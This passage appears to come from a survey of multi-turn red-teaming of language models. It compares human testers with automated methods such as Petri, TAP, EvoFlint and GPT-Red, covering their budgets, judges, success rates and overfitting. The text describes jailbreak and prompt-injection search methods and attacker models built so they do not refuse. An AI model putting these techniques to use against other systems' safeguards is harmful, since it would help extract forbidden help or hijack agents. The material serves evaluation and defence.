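That selection kept up to five attacks for each pair of scenario and model. With 44 scenarios and 22 models, it could keep at most 4,840 attacks, and the benchmark has 4,700. An attack pattern that worked thousands of times against one weak model therefore gets no more entries than one that worked five times against a strong model. This limit is sensible for covering many kinds of failure, but the benchmark no longer shows what contestants usually did. Timing can also distort the results. OpenAI's o3 joined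 late, which may have inflated the success rate of attacks against it, presumably because contestants already had weeks of practice.

Gray Swan relaunched its contest platform in October 2026 with $300,000 in prizes from Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI. Kahn (2026) reports in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* that this competition covers only prompt injection, with new scenarios each week until 2 November. The rules require a human participant to direct each AI agent in the test, and Gray Swan bars anyone who lets an agent run unsupervised. The company also runs private contests for AI developers, in which vetted participants sign confidentiality agreements and sometimes attack models that lack their usual safeguards.

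Skilled people are becoming harder to find. The best performer on the original platform was a lawyer from Melbourne who was good at getting models to break their rules. Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that attacking agents now takes much more technical skill, and that fewer people are both able and willing to do it. The contest community still has about 15,000 members, but Fredrikson said it had taken a lot of work to keep it from shrinking. Some testers hire professionals instead, as was done for the Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks dataset.

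For developers, the main limit of human exercises is volume. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes them as slow to design and run, and unable to supply enough varied attacks to train a model on. People also get tired and bored, whereas a language model can play the same stubborn customer 500 times.

### The attacker-model loop

An attacker model starts from a goal $g$, such as "get a refund that the policy forbids". After $t$ turns, the history $H_t = (x_1, y_1, \dots, x_t, y_t)$ contains every message and reply so far. The judge may also return some feedback $\phi_t$. The attacker $A$ then writes the next message:

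$$x_{t+1} = A(g, H_t, \phi_t) .$$

The target replies with $y_{t+1}$, and the judge evaluates the reply. The loop repeats until the judge records a failure or the conversation reaches its turn limit.

*Risk-Adjusted Harm Scoring for Automated Red Teaming for LLMs in Financial Services* (Dimino, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) uses this loop to test models on misconduct in banking and insurance. Here $g$ is a category of risk. Three judge models label each reply as a refusal, a safe alternative or a harmful disclosure, and a reply counts as harmful if at least two judges label it that way. Each judge also explains its label, and the attacker receives a summary of the explanations before its next turn. A conversation starts only if the target has already withstood the single-prompt version of the request. Success rates from these conversations therefore describe the requests that the target was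 better at refusing, and they aren't directly comparable with rates for all 989 prompts.

Feedback from the judge makes the attacker more efficient, but it also lets the attacker adapt to the judge's mistakes. If the shop's judge wrongly treats every mention of a voucher as a refund, an attacker that reads the judge's explanations will soon start asking about vouchers. Real customers never see such explanations. For these reasons, *ADVERSA* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026) removes the feedback $\phi_t$ and shows the attacker only the target's replies.

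The ADVERSA experiment also shows how little an attack loop may adapt in practice. Owiredu-Ashley ran 15 conversations, one for each pairing of five harmful goals with three targets. A conversation ended when the judges recorded a failure, when the attacker refused to continue twice in a row, or after ten rounds. Four attacks succeeded, three with the first message and one after a change of approach. Fifteen conversations are too few to show that persistence rarely helps, but they do show that a "multi-turn" success rate can consist largely of single-turn successes.

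Running the loop takes little compute. The 15 conversations took 65 minutes on four high-end graphics processors, after Owiredu-Ashley had spent about ten hours of processor time training the attacker on roughly 10,700 examples.

Because the training examples were mostly single prompts and the test required up to ten rounds, the attacker tended during development to stray from its goal as a conversation went on. Owiredu-Ashley calls this attacker drift. If an attacker playing a customer stops pursuing the refund by message six, the conversation no longer tests the refund policy, but the transcript still counts as one in which the bot resisted the attack.

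### Petri, step by step

Petri gives the attacker more to do than write messages. Its attacker, the auditor, also builds the situation in which the target finds itself. Anthropic has since handed development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, so that people across the industry will see the results as neutral. Meridian Labs' *Petri Concepts* sets out the procedure:

1. The auditor reads a seed instruction and plans a scenario. It writes the target's system prompt, declares any tools the target can use, and writes the first user message.
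2. The target replies. It sees the system prompt, the messages and the tools, but neither the seed instruction nor the auditor's plan.
3. The auditor reads the reply and any attempts to use a tool. It then writes another message, makes up the tool's results, or changes the set of tools.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until the auditor ends the conversation or reaches the limit, which is 30 turns by default.
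5. The judge reads the whole transcript and scores it from 1 to 10 on each dimension, with a written justification that cites particular messages.

The judge comes in only at the end, so this loop has no $\phi_t$. The auditor has to assess for itself how the conversation is going.

A seed instruction can be one paragraph long. One built-in seed has the auditor play a user who is entering a manic episode without realising it, to test whether the target supports the user's destructive plans. The auditor invents the person and the details. For the shoe shop, it could also declare an order-lookup tool and make up the purchase record when the bot uses it. No real code runs, so a tester can try a new scenario without building a fake shop.

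The auditor can also roll the conversation back. If the bot refuses the refund at turn three, the auditor can return to the end of turn two and send a different third message. The bot has no record of the abandoned branch, but the auditor does and can use it. Real users can do something similar in chat apps that let them edit earlier messages, but an auditor can do it systematically.

Rollback makes it unclear what counts as one result. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, used Petri at the AI Security Institute and reported three figures for each outcome. If the bot grants the refund only in the second of three branches, the result is 0 for the last branch, 1 for any branch, and one third on average. The any-branch figure, like counting a success in any of several tries, rises with the number of rollbacks. The last-branch figure can undercount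 how often the target recognises the test, because auditors often roll back when it does, which removes the recognition from the last branch.

Writing good seeds takes most of the human effort. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) describes how its developers brainstorm widely, draft rough seeds, and discard those that seem redundant or unclear. They try the drafts on a few models, sometimes including older ones that misbehave more readily, because a seed that elicits no misbehavior from such a model may not be testing anything. Then they read the transcripts and fix the seeds that misled the auditor. Adding background to a seed leaves the auditor less to make up.

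The rest of the cost is computing. Petri 2.0 ran 181 seeds with two auditors, and three judges scored each of the 362 transcripts, giving 1,086 sets of scores per target. A run of the current default set takes a few hours, according to Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*. The auditor usually uses the most tokens (the units of text by which providers charge), since it rereads the conversation and reasons about it at every turn. Over 30 turns without rollbacks, that adds up to 435 readings of earlier exchanges, counting repeats. According to Meridian Labs' *Running Audits*, a weak auditor is the most common reason for disappointing results.

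An auditor left to improvise can also produce unrealistic scenes. Souly and colleagues found that the auditor sometimes gave the target suspiciously convenient tools, returned obviously fake tool results, or did not act like a real user. They replaced the improvised tools with a fixed set copied from a real coding product. Petri itself now offers a realism classifier that can make the auditor rewrite an implausible message before it reaches the target.

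The auditor's instructions can also subtly distort the test. The institute's version included an instruction to look for misaligned behaviour. With it, the auditor sometimes turned a harmless task about improving a model's mathematics into one about doing pupils' homework for them, and the target refused more often. A reader of the results would have thought the target objected to mathematics research. The institute removed the instruction for some of its tests.

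Petri's judge therefore scores the audit as well as the target. It checks whether the auditor set up a coherent scenario, the conversation became repetitive, and the setting was plausible. Meridian Labs' *Interpreting Results* recommends looking at these scores first, because a failed audit provides no evidence about the target. People still have to read transcripts. When a judge model flagged possible sabotage in the institute's tests, reviewers checked a subset of the flagged transcripts and found only false alarms.

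### Attacker refusals

Most language models have had safety training, so an attacker model may refuse to write the message the tester needs. In preliminary trials by Owiredu-Ashley, GPT-4 refused about 85% of requests to generate an attack. Each refusal uses up a turn without testing the target. If the software counts that turn as a failed attack, the target looks safer than it is.

The effect can be large. Suppose each message that the attacker actually sends has probability $p$ of success, independently of the others, and the attacker refuses to write a share $\rho$ of its messages. The chance of at least one success in $T$ turns is

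$$1 - \left(1 - (1-\rho)\,p\right)^{T} .$$

With $p = 0.05$ and ten turns, an attacker that never refuses succeeds 40% of the time, while one with an 85% refusal rate succeeds only 7% of the time against the same target.

An attacker's refusals can also distort comparisons. An attacker is likely to refuse more often when the goal is more harmful, so the most dangerous categories may appear best defended. Even with the same goals, it can refuse more often with some targets than others, because it reads each target's replies before it writes. Owiredu-Ashley's trained attacker still refused three times with Gemini 3.1 Pro, but never with the other two targets. That was three of 41 rounds, which probably changed the results little.

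Testers usually deal with this by choosing or making an attacker that does not refuse. Owiredu-Ashley trained one, other researchers take an open model and suppress its tendency to refuse, and OpenAI has internal models without the usual refusal training. Outside testers who rely on commercial models have fewer options, and providers may block accounts that send too many harmful requests. At a minimum, a tester can log refusals separately and report how many attacks each target received. This won't catch an attacker that complies but writes a request so mild that the target has no reason to refuse it.

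### Branching and pruning

A single run of the attacker loop produces one conversation. If the customer's third message makes the bot more likely to refuse, the remaining messages still have to continue from that point. Search procedures try several continuations and keep the promising ones.

In a tree search over turns, the attacker writes several candidate messages at each point and the target replies to each one. With four candidates at each point and five turns, the tree has $4 + 4^2 + \dots + 4^5 = 1{,}364$ replies. If the search prunes the tree after every turn, keeping only the three partial conversations that a judge scores highest, the target writes four replies in the first turn and twelve in each of the next four, or 52 in all. The search stops when a conversation succeeds or the tree reaches its maximum depth.

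TAP, the best-known tree search for this purpose, branches over rewrites of a single prompt instead of turns. It extends PAIR, in which an attacker model drafts a prompt and revises it after reading the target's refusal, often succeeding in fewer than 20 queries. This kind of search can easily be adapted to extend conversations, since it needs only a list of candidates and a score for each. Petri's rollback is similar but less structured, since the auditor chooses when to branch and no rule determines which branches to drop.

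The search prunes unfinished conversations by their scores, which can be misleading. A customer who spends two messages on small talk has made no measurable progress towards a refund, so the search will probably drop that conversation, even if it would have worked by turn five. The search therefore favours attacks that show early progress. It also favours replies that the judge overrates, because choosing the highest of many scores tends to select errors as well as real successes. A tester who reports a success should also report the size of the tree.

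Attackers do appear to use a fixed number of attempts more effectively when they get feedback. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI let the same attacker model query a target either in independent attempts or in sequence, where each attempt could build on the last. They report that the sequential attacker succeeded more often for the same number of queries, and that its advantage grew as the number increased.

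### Evolutionary archives

Once a tree search finds an attack that works, little in the method directs it toward a different one. Evolutionary archives are designed to find many different attacks. The tester divides the possible attacks into a grid, keeps the best one found so far in each cell, and makes new candidates by altering or combining the ones already there. A new attack is compared only with the one in its own cell, so a very effective trick for obtaining refunds cannot replace a mediocre one for obtaining customers' addresses. Rainbow Teaming, an early system of this kind, filled a grid of risk categories and attack styles with single prompts.

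*EvoFlint* (Qiao, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to conversations. It stores plans instead of finished transcripts. A plan is a sequence of phases, each with an objective in ordinary language and a number of turns. To test a plan, EvoFlint first has a model adapt it to a specific harmful goal. An attacker model then improvises the messages, and a judge model scores every reply. The conversation stops after ten turns, after three refusals in a row, or when the attack has clearly succeeded.

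Every plan $s$ gets two fitness scores:

$$\mathbf{f}(s) = \left( f_{\text{asr}}(s),\; f_{\text{peak}}(s) \right) .$$

The first is the share of trial conversations that end in a violation, and the second is the highest severity, from 0 to 1, of any reply in any trial. One plan beats another (the technical term is Pareto dominance) if it is at least as good on both scores and better on one. Take three plans for getting money out of the shoe shop:

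- Plan A wins a partial refund in two of three trials, for scores of about 0.67 and 0.75.
- Plan B wins a full refund in one of three, for 0.33 and 1.
- Plan C never wins anything, but the bot once wavered, which gives 0 and 0.5.

Neither A nor B beats the other, so the search can keep both. C loses to each but would beat a plan that got only flat refusals and so scored 0 on both counts. The search can therefore learn from near misses, which a simple record of success and failure would not show.

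EvoFlint's grid has one cell for each of six risk categories. Instead of dividing the cells further by style, it measures how unusual a plan is. A language model's numerical representation of text, an embedding, turns the plan's description into a point $e(s)$, and the novelty of the plan is its average distance from its $k$ nearest neighbours in the cell:

$$\text{novelty}(s) = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{i=1}^{k} \lVert e(s) - e(s_i) \rVert .$$

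The plan is also ranked for fitness among the same neighbours. It enters the archive if no existing member beats it on novelty and local rank together. When the cell holds more than 15 plans, the one with the worst combined rank is removed. These rules will usually reject a tenth near-copy of a successful plan, but may let a weaker, more unusual plan stay.

A language model writes new plans in four ways. For about 35% of them, the model reads a plan's transcripts, identifies where the attack went wrong and revises the plan. Another 35% are free variations that ignore the transcripts, 20% combine phases from two plans, and 10% start from the risk category alone. After each generation, another model writes down one to three lessons about the target. The system passes these on to later plans and drops lessons that don't seem to help.

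Qiao and colleagues ran five generations, with 15 new candidates per cell and three trials for each. That comes to 1,350 conversations and up to 13,500 replies for one target, not counting the starting plans or the final evaluation. For GPT-4o, the final archive held 39 plans. On a standard list of 159 harmful behaviours, EvoFlint succeeded on 98.7% against GPT-4o, 94.3% against Qwen3-32B, 59.7% against GPT-5.4 and 35.8% against Claude Sonnet 4.6. It averaged 72.1%, compared with 44.0% for X-Teaming, the strongest of six earlier methods.

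The comparison is less even than these averages suggest. Each method ran in its default configuration, so they may not all have had the same number of tries. X-Teaming completed only 94 of the 159 behaviours against Claude, and the other five methods faced a different Qwen model. EvoFlint had also run its search against each target for five generations beforehand. Its lead shows what a long search can add, but not how well the method would do with an equal budget.

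Success rates by category are more useful to a developer than a single rate for each model, because they show where the model needs work. Both models were weakest on cybercrime, where EvoFlint succeeded on 91% of the goals against Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 88% against GPT-5.4. On chemical and biological goals, it never succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4.6 but succeeded on 47% against GPT-5.4.

EvoFlint's scores are quite noisy. With three trials, a plan that works 20% of the time has a 51% chance of showing no successes. The peak score can be too high because it is the maximum over as many as 30 replies. If the judge gave an undeserved top score to a random 2% of replies, 45% of worthless plans with 30 replies would have at least one. GPT-4o was the only judge, so the archive may have evolved partly towards its errors. The novelty score applies to descriptions of plans, so two plans that read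 very differently could still lead to similar conversations.

### Attackers trained by reinforcement learning

EvoFlint changes its plans but not the attacker model. Reinforcement learning instead adjusts the attacker model's parameters so that outputs that earned a high reward become more likely. Most of the computation happens during this training, before the test. The trained attacker can then be used on a new target without starting the search from scratch.

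Trained attackers usually produce too narrow a range of attacks. When one pattern of message earns a reward, training makes it more common, and the attacker may stop trying anything else, as Huang and colleagues' attackers did. According to OpenAI, automated attackers tend to fail either by repeating known strategies or by producing new ones that don't work. To counter this, *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024) added a reward for attacks that differ from one another.

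GPT-Red, which OpenAI announced in July 2026, gets much of its variety from its opponents. It learns by self-play, meaning that the attacker and the models it attacks, the defenders, train at the same time. Most of this training concerns prompt injection, not conversation. A typical round goes as follows:

1. The system picks a task, a defender, a place for the attack (such as the body of one email) and a malicious goal.
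2. GPT-Red drafts an attack, tries it on the defender, reads the result and revises. The feedback can include the defender's full output, verdicts from judge models, and the probabilities that the defender assigned to its own words.
3. GPT-Red submits one final attack, and the system throws away the trial runs. Automatic checks then decide whether the attack is valid.
4. The defender carries on with its task, with the attack in place.
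5. Reinforcement learning updates both models according to their rewards.

If $v$ is 1 for a valid attack and 0 otherwise, and $s$ measures its success, the attacker's reward is

$$R_{\text{attacker}} = v \cdot s .$$

The defender earns its reward by resisting the attack and finishing its original task, so it can't do well by refusing everything. The validity check on the attacker is just as important. Without it, GPT-Red could win by editing things that no outsider controls, as if the customer in the refund test could rewrite the shop's policy.

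As the defenders learn to resist one attack, GPT-Red stops being rewarded for it and has to find another. Wallace and colleagues saw the attacker's success rate repeatedly dip and recover this way during training. In early runs with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. With many defenders, each resistant to different attacks, it learned to probe for the weaknesses of the defender it was attacking, and the attacks it found did not always work on other models.

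Conversations are a minor part of this work. In some training tasks, GPT-Red writes several user turns to steer the defender towards giving help that the defender's policy forbids. The reward in these tasks measures how close the defender's answer comes to the most harmful one possible. One filter rejects attacks that already contain the harmful content and only ask the defender to rework it, for example by translating it. Another rejects attacks that don't look like plausible user conversations. OpenAI's main results for GPT-Red concern prompt injection, so they are weak evidence about how well it converses.

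Training GPT-Red took far more computing than the other methods require. OpenAI started from GPT-5.5 and used roughly as much computing as it uses for the reinforcement learning of its recent production models. It justifies this by using GPT-Red's attacks to train new models, starting with GPT-5.6, but that training also makes GPT-Red's test results harder to interpret. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol fails on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections. This is some evidence that GPT-5.6 Sol is more robust, since GPT-Red could break nearly every earlier model it faced, but GPT-5.6 had trained on attacks from the same source.

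### What each method optimises

None of these procedures rewards a conversation for resembling real use unless a tester adds that as a goal. Contestants try to win prizes, an attacker model follows its instructions, and a search optimizes for the judge's score. GPT-Red's plausibility filter only sets a minimum, so an attack that barely passes gets as much reward as one that any customer might have written. Qiao and colleagues suggest scoring plans on how well they fit a realistic persona, which would shift the archive towards attackers that a product is likely to face, but they have not yet tried it.

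| | People | Attacker models | Search and trained attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Pay or prizes, plus staff time: $171,800 in prizes for one month-long contest | Computing for each conversation, plus work on seeds: a few hours for Petri's default set | 1,350 or more conversations per target for EvoFlint; a very large training run for GPT-Red |
| Adaptivity | Within a conversation and from one to the next, until the person tires or time runs out | Within a conversation; with rollback, also between branches | Across whole populations of conversations; GPT-Red also adapts to defenders that are learning |
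| What it optimises | Earnings: tasks completed for crowdworkers, successes and speed for contestants | The goal in its instructions, and the judge's approval if it sees the feedback | The judge's score, directly and over many tries |
| Effect on naturalness | Human wording, but templates and contest habits creep in | Fluent messages, but sometimes implausible users, tools and settings | Drifts towards whatever scores well, unless a filter or an extra score holds it back |

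## Experiments comparing people with automated attackers

People have beaten automated attackers in some published experiments and lost in others. In 2024, professional testers got harmful answers from defended models that automated attacks had rarely broken. In 2025, records from a set of security puzzles showed that people who used scripts solved more of them than people who typed their attacks by hand. In 2026, OpenAI's trained attacker GPT-Red outperformed the entrants in a public competition. In each case the two sides had different budgets, information or tasks, which could explain much of the result.

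### Professional testers against single prompts

The Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks dataset comes from an experiment by Li, Han and colleagues (2024), reported in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*. Experienced testers used an ordinary chat window to attack four defended versions of a small Llama 3 model, pursuing 240 harmful goals from HarmBench, a widely used list. Most of the testers had already attacked at least three leading models before those models were released.

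Each tester had up to 30 minutes per goal. If the first tester got only part of a harmful answer, a second started from scratch. A reviewer checked apparent successes, and if the reviewer rejected one, a third tester tried the goal. GPT-4o made the final check.

Six automated attacks had the same goals, but each had to succeed with a single prompt. Li and colleagues counted a goal as an automated success if any of the six attacks achieved it. Even so, people's success rate was between 19.6 and 65.4 percentage points higher on three of the defences. On the fourth, CYGNET, people succeeded on 70.4% of goals. Automated attacks had scored 0% in the CYGNET developers' own tests, but Li and colleagues did not rerun those attacks and advise against comparing the two figures directly.

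The published dataset contains 537 successful conversations with 2,912 user messages, an average of about 5.4 each. Of the successful conversations on HarmBench goals, 91.6% took more than one turn. Nobody asked the testers to try using only one message, so this does not show that the goals required more than one.

Li and colleagues also warn against treating the experiment as a fair contest. The testers had a time limit but could send unlimited messages and choose among three settings for the model's randomness, while the automated attacks ran for a preset number of steps. Two of the automated attacks had the advantage of reading the model's internal values. The human testers cost orders of magnitude more than the automated attacks. The experiment left out Crescendo, the automated method closest to what the testers did, because its code was not yet public.

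CYGNET resisted automated attacks better than a related defence called RR, but the human testers broke CYGNET more often than RR. The evidence for this reversal is weaker because the automated results for CYGNET came from a different experiment.

The testers had more trouble with a second task. An earlier project had tried to remove knowledge about dangerous biology from a model, and the testers tried to recover it with 43 questions. They lacked the specialist training the task called for and found 30 minutes too short, so Li and colleagues removed the limit and stopped after a total of 240 hours. People still beat the six automated attacks combined by 25.6 percentage points, or 11 questions.

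### Extra turns or extra tries

Li and colleagues compared human attackers, who held conversations, with programs, which sent single prompts, so the gap could come from the people, the conversations or both. Gibbs, Kosak-Hine and colleagues (2024) isolated the effect of format in *Emerging Vulnerabilities in Frontier Models*. They prepared coded requests that could be sent either as one prompt or split across several messages. They tested 382 of these on eight models and labelled the replies by hand. The single prompts succeeded 21.0% of the time and the conversations 24.1%.

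The difference between formats is small on average but larger for some models. Of the attacks that worked on Claude 3 Opus in at least one format, 41.7% worked only as a conversation and 8.3% only as a single prompt. With GPT-3.5, a third worked only as a single prompt and none only as a conversation. The samples are small, with 382 items split among eight models, or about 48 each. The Opus percentages match 5 and 1 out of 12. If those are the counts, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 22% of the time. Models also answer the same prompt differently between runs, which alone creates some disagreement between the formats.

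Extra turns help an attacker in two ways. The target's earlier replies stay in its context and may make it more likely to continue. The attacker can also use each reply to adjust the next message. Gibbs and colleagues used fixed messages, so they measured only the effect on the target.

An attacker can learn from a target's replies without holding a conversation. Wallace and colleagues found that sequential attempts beat independent ones in an experiment where the attacker kept its notes between attempts, but each attempt filled the same slot in a fresh copy of the target's conversation. Some of the apparent power of multi-turn attacks may therefore come from feedback that an attacker could also get by sending separate prompts.

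Budgets differ among automated methods too. Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MT-JailBench*, ran five multi-turn methods on 159 HarmBench goals, first with each method's original settings and up to 50 exchanges with the target. They then limited every method to ten exchanges, with no restarts and at most three retries per turn. Finally, they counted a success only if three different judges agreed. The success rates against GPT-5 were as follows:

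| Method | Original settings, own judge | Ten exchanges, own judge | Ten exchanges, three judges agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of Attack | 81.1% | 45.9% | 11.3% |
| Foot-In-The-Door | 71.1% | 65.4% | 7.6% |
| X-Teaming | 56.6% | 31.8% | 25.2% |
| ActorBreaker | 35.2% | 15.1% | 10.7% |
| Crescendo | 24.1% | 24.8% | 18.3% |

Crescendo and Foot-In-The-Door swapped places, with Crescendo rising from last to second. The smaller budget hurt Chain of Attack most, while most of Foot-In-The-Door's original score came from a lenient judge. Some of the final differences are tiny, such as the one-goal gap between Chain of Attack and ActorBreaker.

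X-Teaming and Crescendo, the two methods that did best under equal conditions, write each message after reading the target's last reply, while the other three plan their messages in advance. When Zhang and colleagues replaced Crescendo's way of writing messages with another method's and kept the rest, its success rate fell substantially. This suggests that adapting within a conversation helps.

Extra runs also help. X-Teaming makes a different plan for each run, while Crescendo follows one general plan and relies on randomness for variety. With the other components held equal, both reached similar success rates after enough runs, though Crescendo did so in fewer runs. Directly comparing the effect of more turns with that of more attempts would also require an attacker that uses its ten exchanges for ten separate prompts, which Zhang and colleagues did not include.

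### Scripts against typing by hand

The puzzle data come from Crucible, a free website run by the security company Dreadnode. In a typical challenge, the player wins by extracting a secret string from a system built on a language model. Players can type into a chat window or send messages from a program. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on 30 challenges, made between February 2024 and March 2025. Users who automated at least part of their work on a challenge solved it 69.5% of the time, compared with 47.6% for those who worked only by hand.

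Automation had the higher success rate on 25 of the 30 challenges, although on many of them only a handful of users automated anything. One possible explanation is that these users picked easier challenges. The published figures make it possible to check. If $n_c$ is the number of users who automated challenge $c$ and $m_c$ is the success rate of manual users on it, then manual users facing the same mix of challenges would have succeeded at a rate of

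$$\frac{\sum_c n_c\, m_c}{\sum_c n_c} \approx 0.48 .$$

This is almost the same as the actual manual rate, so the choice of challenges explains very little of the gap.

The number of attempts probably explains much more. Only 1.97% of individual attempts succeeded, and at such a low rate, making more attempts greatly raises the chance that at least one succeeds. Mulla and colleagues report an average of 472.5 attempts per automated session and 8.0 per manual one. The automated figure can't be right for all 868 automated sessions, because they would then contain about 410,000 attempts, nearly twice the number in the dataset. If the manual average is correct, the automated sessions averaged at most about 72 attempts, which is still nine times the manual average.

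The number of attempts also helped determine which sessions counted as automated. Mulla and colleagues first labelled sessions with more than 1,000 requests as automated and those with ten or fewer as manual, then used a classifier and two language models to sort the less obvious cases. A curious visitor who gave up after five messages therefore counts as a manual failure. Users also chose their own approach, and those who write scripts are likely to be more determined and more skilled to begin with.

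Solving times are even harder to interpret. Successful manual users took a median of 1.5 minutes, compared with 11.6 minutes for those who automated, but this comparison may be skewed because few people would write a program for a puzzle they could solve in two minutes. Mulla and colleagues also contradict themselves about which kinds of challenge people solve faster.

Crucible suits automation because a program can check immediately whether an attack has succeeded. In one challenge, a script found the secret on its 614th try. Suppose the shoe shop's bot knew a staff discount code. A script could send hundreds of variations of a request and stop as soon as the code appeared. It would be harder for the script to judge whether the bot had been too generous to a customer with a sad story. *Revisiting AI Red Teaming*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, likewise describes automation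 as useful for clearly bounded exercises, but says that deciding what counts as a failure often remains subjective.

The results from Crucible are compatible with those of Li and colleagues because the tasks and the automated attackers differed. On Crucible, many small variations were quick to try and easy to check. Li and colleagues' testers needed a substantial harmful answer that would satisfy a reviewer, and the automated attackers they were compared with could not hold a conversation. Automation on Crucible also involved a lot of human work. People wrote or adapted the scripts, and in more than half of the cases that Mulla and colleagues counted as automated, they also typed by hand.

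Language models have since attempted such challenges on their own. *AIRTBench* (2025) gives a model the same starting information that human participants receive on Crucible and counts a challenge as solved when the model submits the secret string. According to a summary in *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026), the best models solved up to 61% of 70 challenges, and on difficult ones they were more than 5,000 times as efficient as people. In Mulla and colleagues' records, a person's solving time runs from the first attempt to the successful one, including any breaks. If AIRTBench timed people the same way, its efficiency figure partly reflects time they spent away from the challenge.

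### GPT-Red against contest entries

Wallace and colleagues tested GPT-Red on scenarios from a late-2025 prompt-injection contest. They replaced the human-written attack in each scenario with one that a model wrote to target GPT-5.1. An ordinary model, GPT-5.5, roughly matched the people when it wrote a single attack without access to the target. It did better when it could test drafts on the target. GPT-Red did better still and succeeded in far more scenarios than the people had.

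The human results may partly reflect how the organisers selected attacks. The contest appears to be the one described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), whose benchmark contains 2,679 attacks covering 41 kinds of unwanted behaviour. The organisers kept only successful attacks, up to nine for each pairing of model and behaviour. If Wallace and colleagues used this benchmark, that selection favours people. But many of the attacks would have been written for models other than GPT-5.1, which favours GPT-Red because it could practise on GPT-5.1 itself.

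GPT-Red had also trained against a range of earlier OpenAI models. Counting its queries and the contestants' messages during the test omits both this training and the contestants' years of experience.

Wallace and colleagues add that people may find new scenarios or kinds of attack that GPT-Red would not produce. Their comparison could not show this, because the contest fixed the scenarios and goals in advance. The comparison also covered prompt injection, not conversation.

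A developer named Dheekonda told Help Net Security's *AI red teaming agents change how LLMs get tested* that nobody had formally compared another automated tester with human experts. Dheekonda thought skilled people were still better at persuasion that depends heavily on context and at finding new kinds of exploit. This is plausible, but it is a developer's impression rather than a measurement.

### What an equal budget would mean

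A fairer experiment would give people and programs equal resources, but it is not obvious which resource to hold equal. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, point out that an attempt is far easier for a program to make than for a person. GCG, one of the six automated attacks that Li and colleagues used, typically takes 500 steps with 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries. No person could send that many messages. But a program that needs many more attempts than a person may finish sooner or find more failures in a day.

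People also differ greatly in skill. A public contest attracts both experts and beginners, and Nasr and colleagues note that some entrants submit the same thing over and over, possibly by script. The average contestant's results therefore understate what a capable attacker could do. Counting a scenario as broken if anyone breaks it instead favors people over the program, because people get hundreds of independent starts while the program may have had only one.

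Even paid testers decide how hard to try. *IH-Challenge* (2026) reports a test in which 127 remote workers in the United States attacked GPT-5-Mini and a hardened version of it. They averaged 33 attempts per task against the original and succeeded on 36.2% of tasks. Against the hardened version, they averaged 52 attempts per task and succeeded on 11.7%. The success rate per task fell by a factor of about three, while the rate per attempt fell from 1.5% to 0.4%, a factor of nearly four. The workers partly compensated for the stronger defence by trying harder, which a program with a fixed number of steps would not do.

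A tester could instead give each side the same budget for salaries or computing. The results would help a developer decide which to spend more on, but they would soon be out of date because the price of computing changes much faster than what experts charge for their time.

### How the instructions change what testers find

Even with equal budgets, people and automated attackers would still have different instructions. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviews 190 automated methods and 38 exercises with people. Instructions for attacker models usually assign a role and often say that ethical limits do not apply. Instructions for people tend to begin with an objective and often list things that participants must not do. When an attacker model beats a group of people, some of its advantage may come from having fewer rules to follow.

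Feffer and colleagues measured the effect of instructions, starting with five real sets written for people. A language model rewrote each set for three kinds of harm at three levels of detail, which gave 45 versions. One attacker model, GLM-4.7-Flash, then produced 100 attacks from each version and used them on five open models. No people took part. Of the 22,500 attacks, 20,812 gave usable results.

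Naming the harm more precisely did not reliably help. Attacks succeeded 18.3% of the time when the instructions gave only a broad category, 16.1% when they named a subcategory, and 17.3% when they also named a specific harm. The pattern varied with the subject:

- For physical harm, the success rate fell steadily as the instructions became more specific, from 14.6% to 12.5%.
- For threats to people's autonomy, it fell from 19.2% to 15.3%.
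- For psychological harm, it dropped from 20.7% to 16.0% and then rose to 22.7%.

Against GLM-5.2, a heavily guarded target, attacks aimed at physical harm in general succeeded 13.9% of the time, but those based on more specific instructions succeeded only about 5%. Feffer and colleagues think that naming a severe harm made the model more likely to refuse.

Instructions with worked examples had a success rate of 21.7%, compared with 14.4% for those without. Instructions with explicit definitions of harm had a lower success rate than those without, 15.1% compared with 18.7%. Both results are much less certain than the size of the experiment suggests, because rewriting did not change whether a set of instructions had examples or definitions. Each comparison therefore rests on only five original texts, which differed in many other ways.

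Medium-length instructions also did worse than short or long ones. Long instructions had the highest raw success rate, at 19.2%, but short ones did best after the analysis adjusted for the other factors, so it is unclear which of the two a tester should choose.

Changing the kind of harm named in the instructions typically shifted the odds of success by a factor of 1.24, and changing the target model typically shifted them by a factor of 1.31. Together, the instructions and the target accounted for about a tenth of the variation between individual attacks. The main patterns held when Feffer and colleagues repeated the experiment with a stronger attacker.

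These results matter for anyone who treats a low success rate as a sign of safety. If the shoe shop tells its testers to try to get a refund after 30 days, they may never discover that the bot also gives out other customers' addresses. People might respond to such instructions differently from GLM-4.7-Flash, because they can ask the organiser what a vague sentence means, or get bored with the refund and try something else.

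## Transfer experiments and overfitting to the tested model

Once a simulated customer has talked a shoe shop's bot into a refund, the tester can save the customer's messages and send them to every bot the shop considers later. But the tester found these messages by searching for ones that worked on one bot, at one time, according to one judge. They may work much less well with a different bot, time or judge, a problem statisticians call overfitting.

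A set of adversarial conversations can overfit to four things, and each needs a different check:

- The target model. The tester replays the saved conversations on other models and also generates new ones for each model.
- The target's version at one date. The tester runs both the old set and a newly generated one on the current version. If only the new set succeeds, the developer has fixed the old conversations but not the weakness behind them.
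- The judge used during generation. The tester gives the saved transcripts to a judge that had no part in producing them.
- The attacker's own habits. The tester runs a different attacker on the same target and checks whether it finds other failures.

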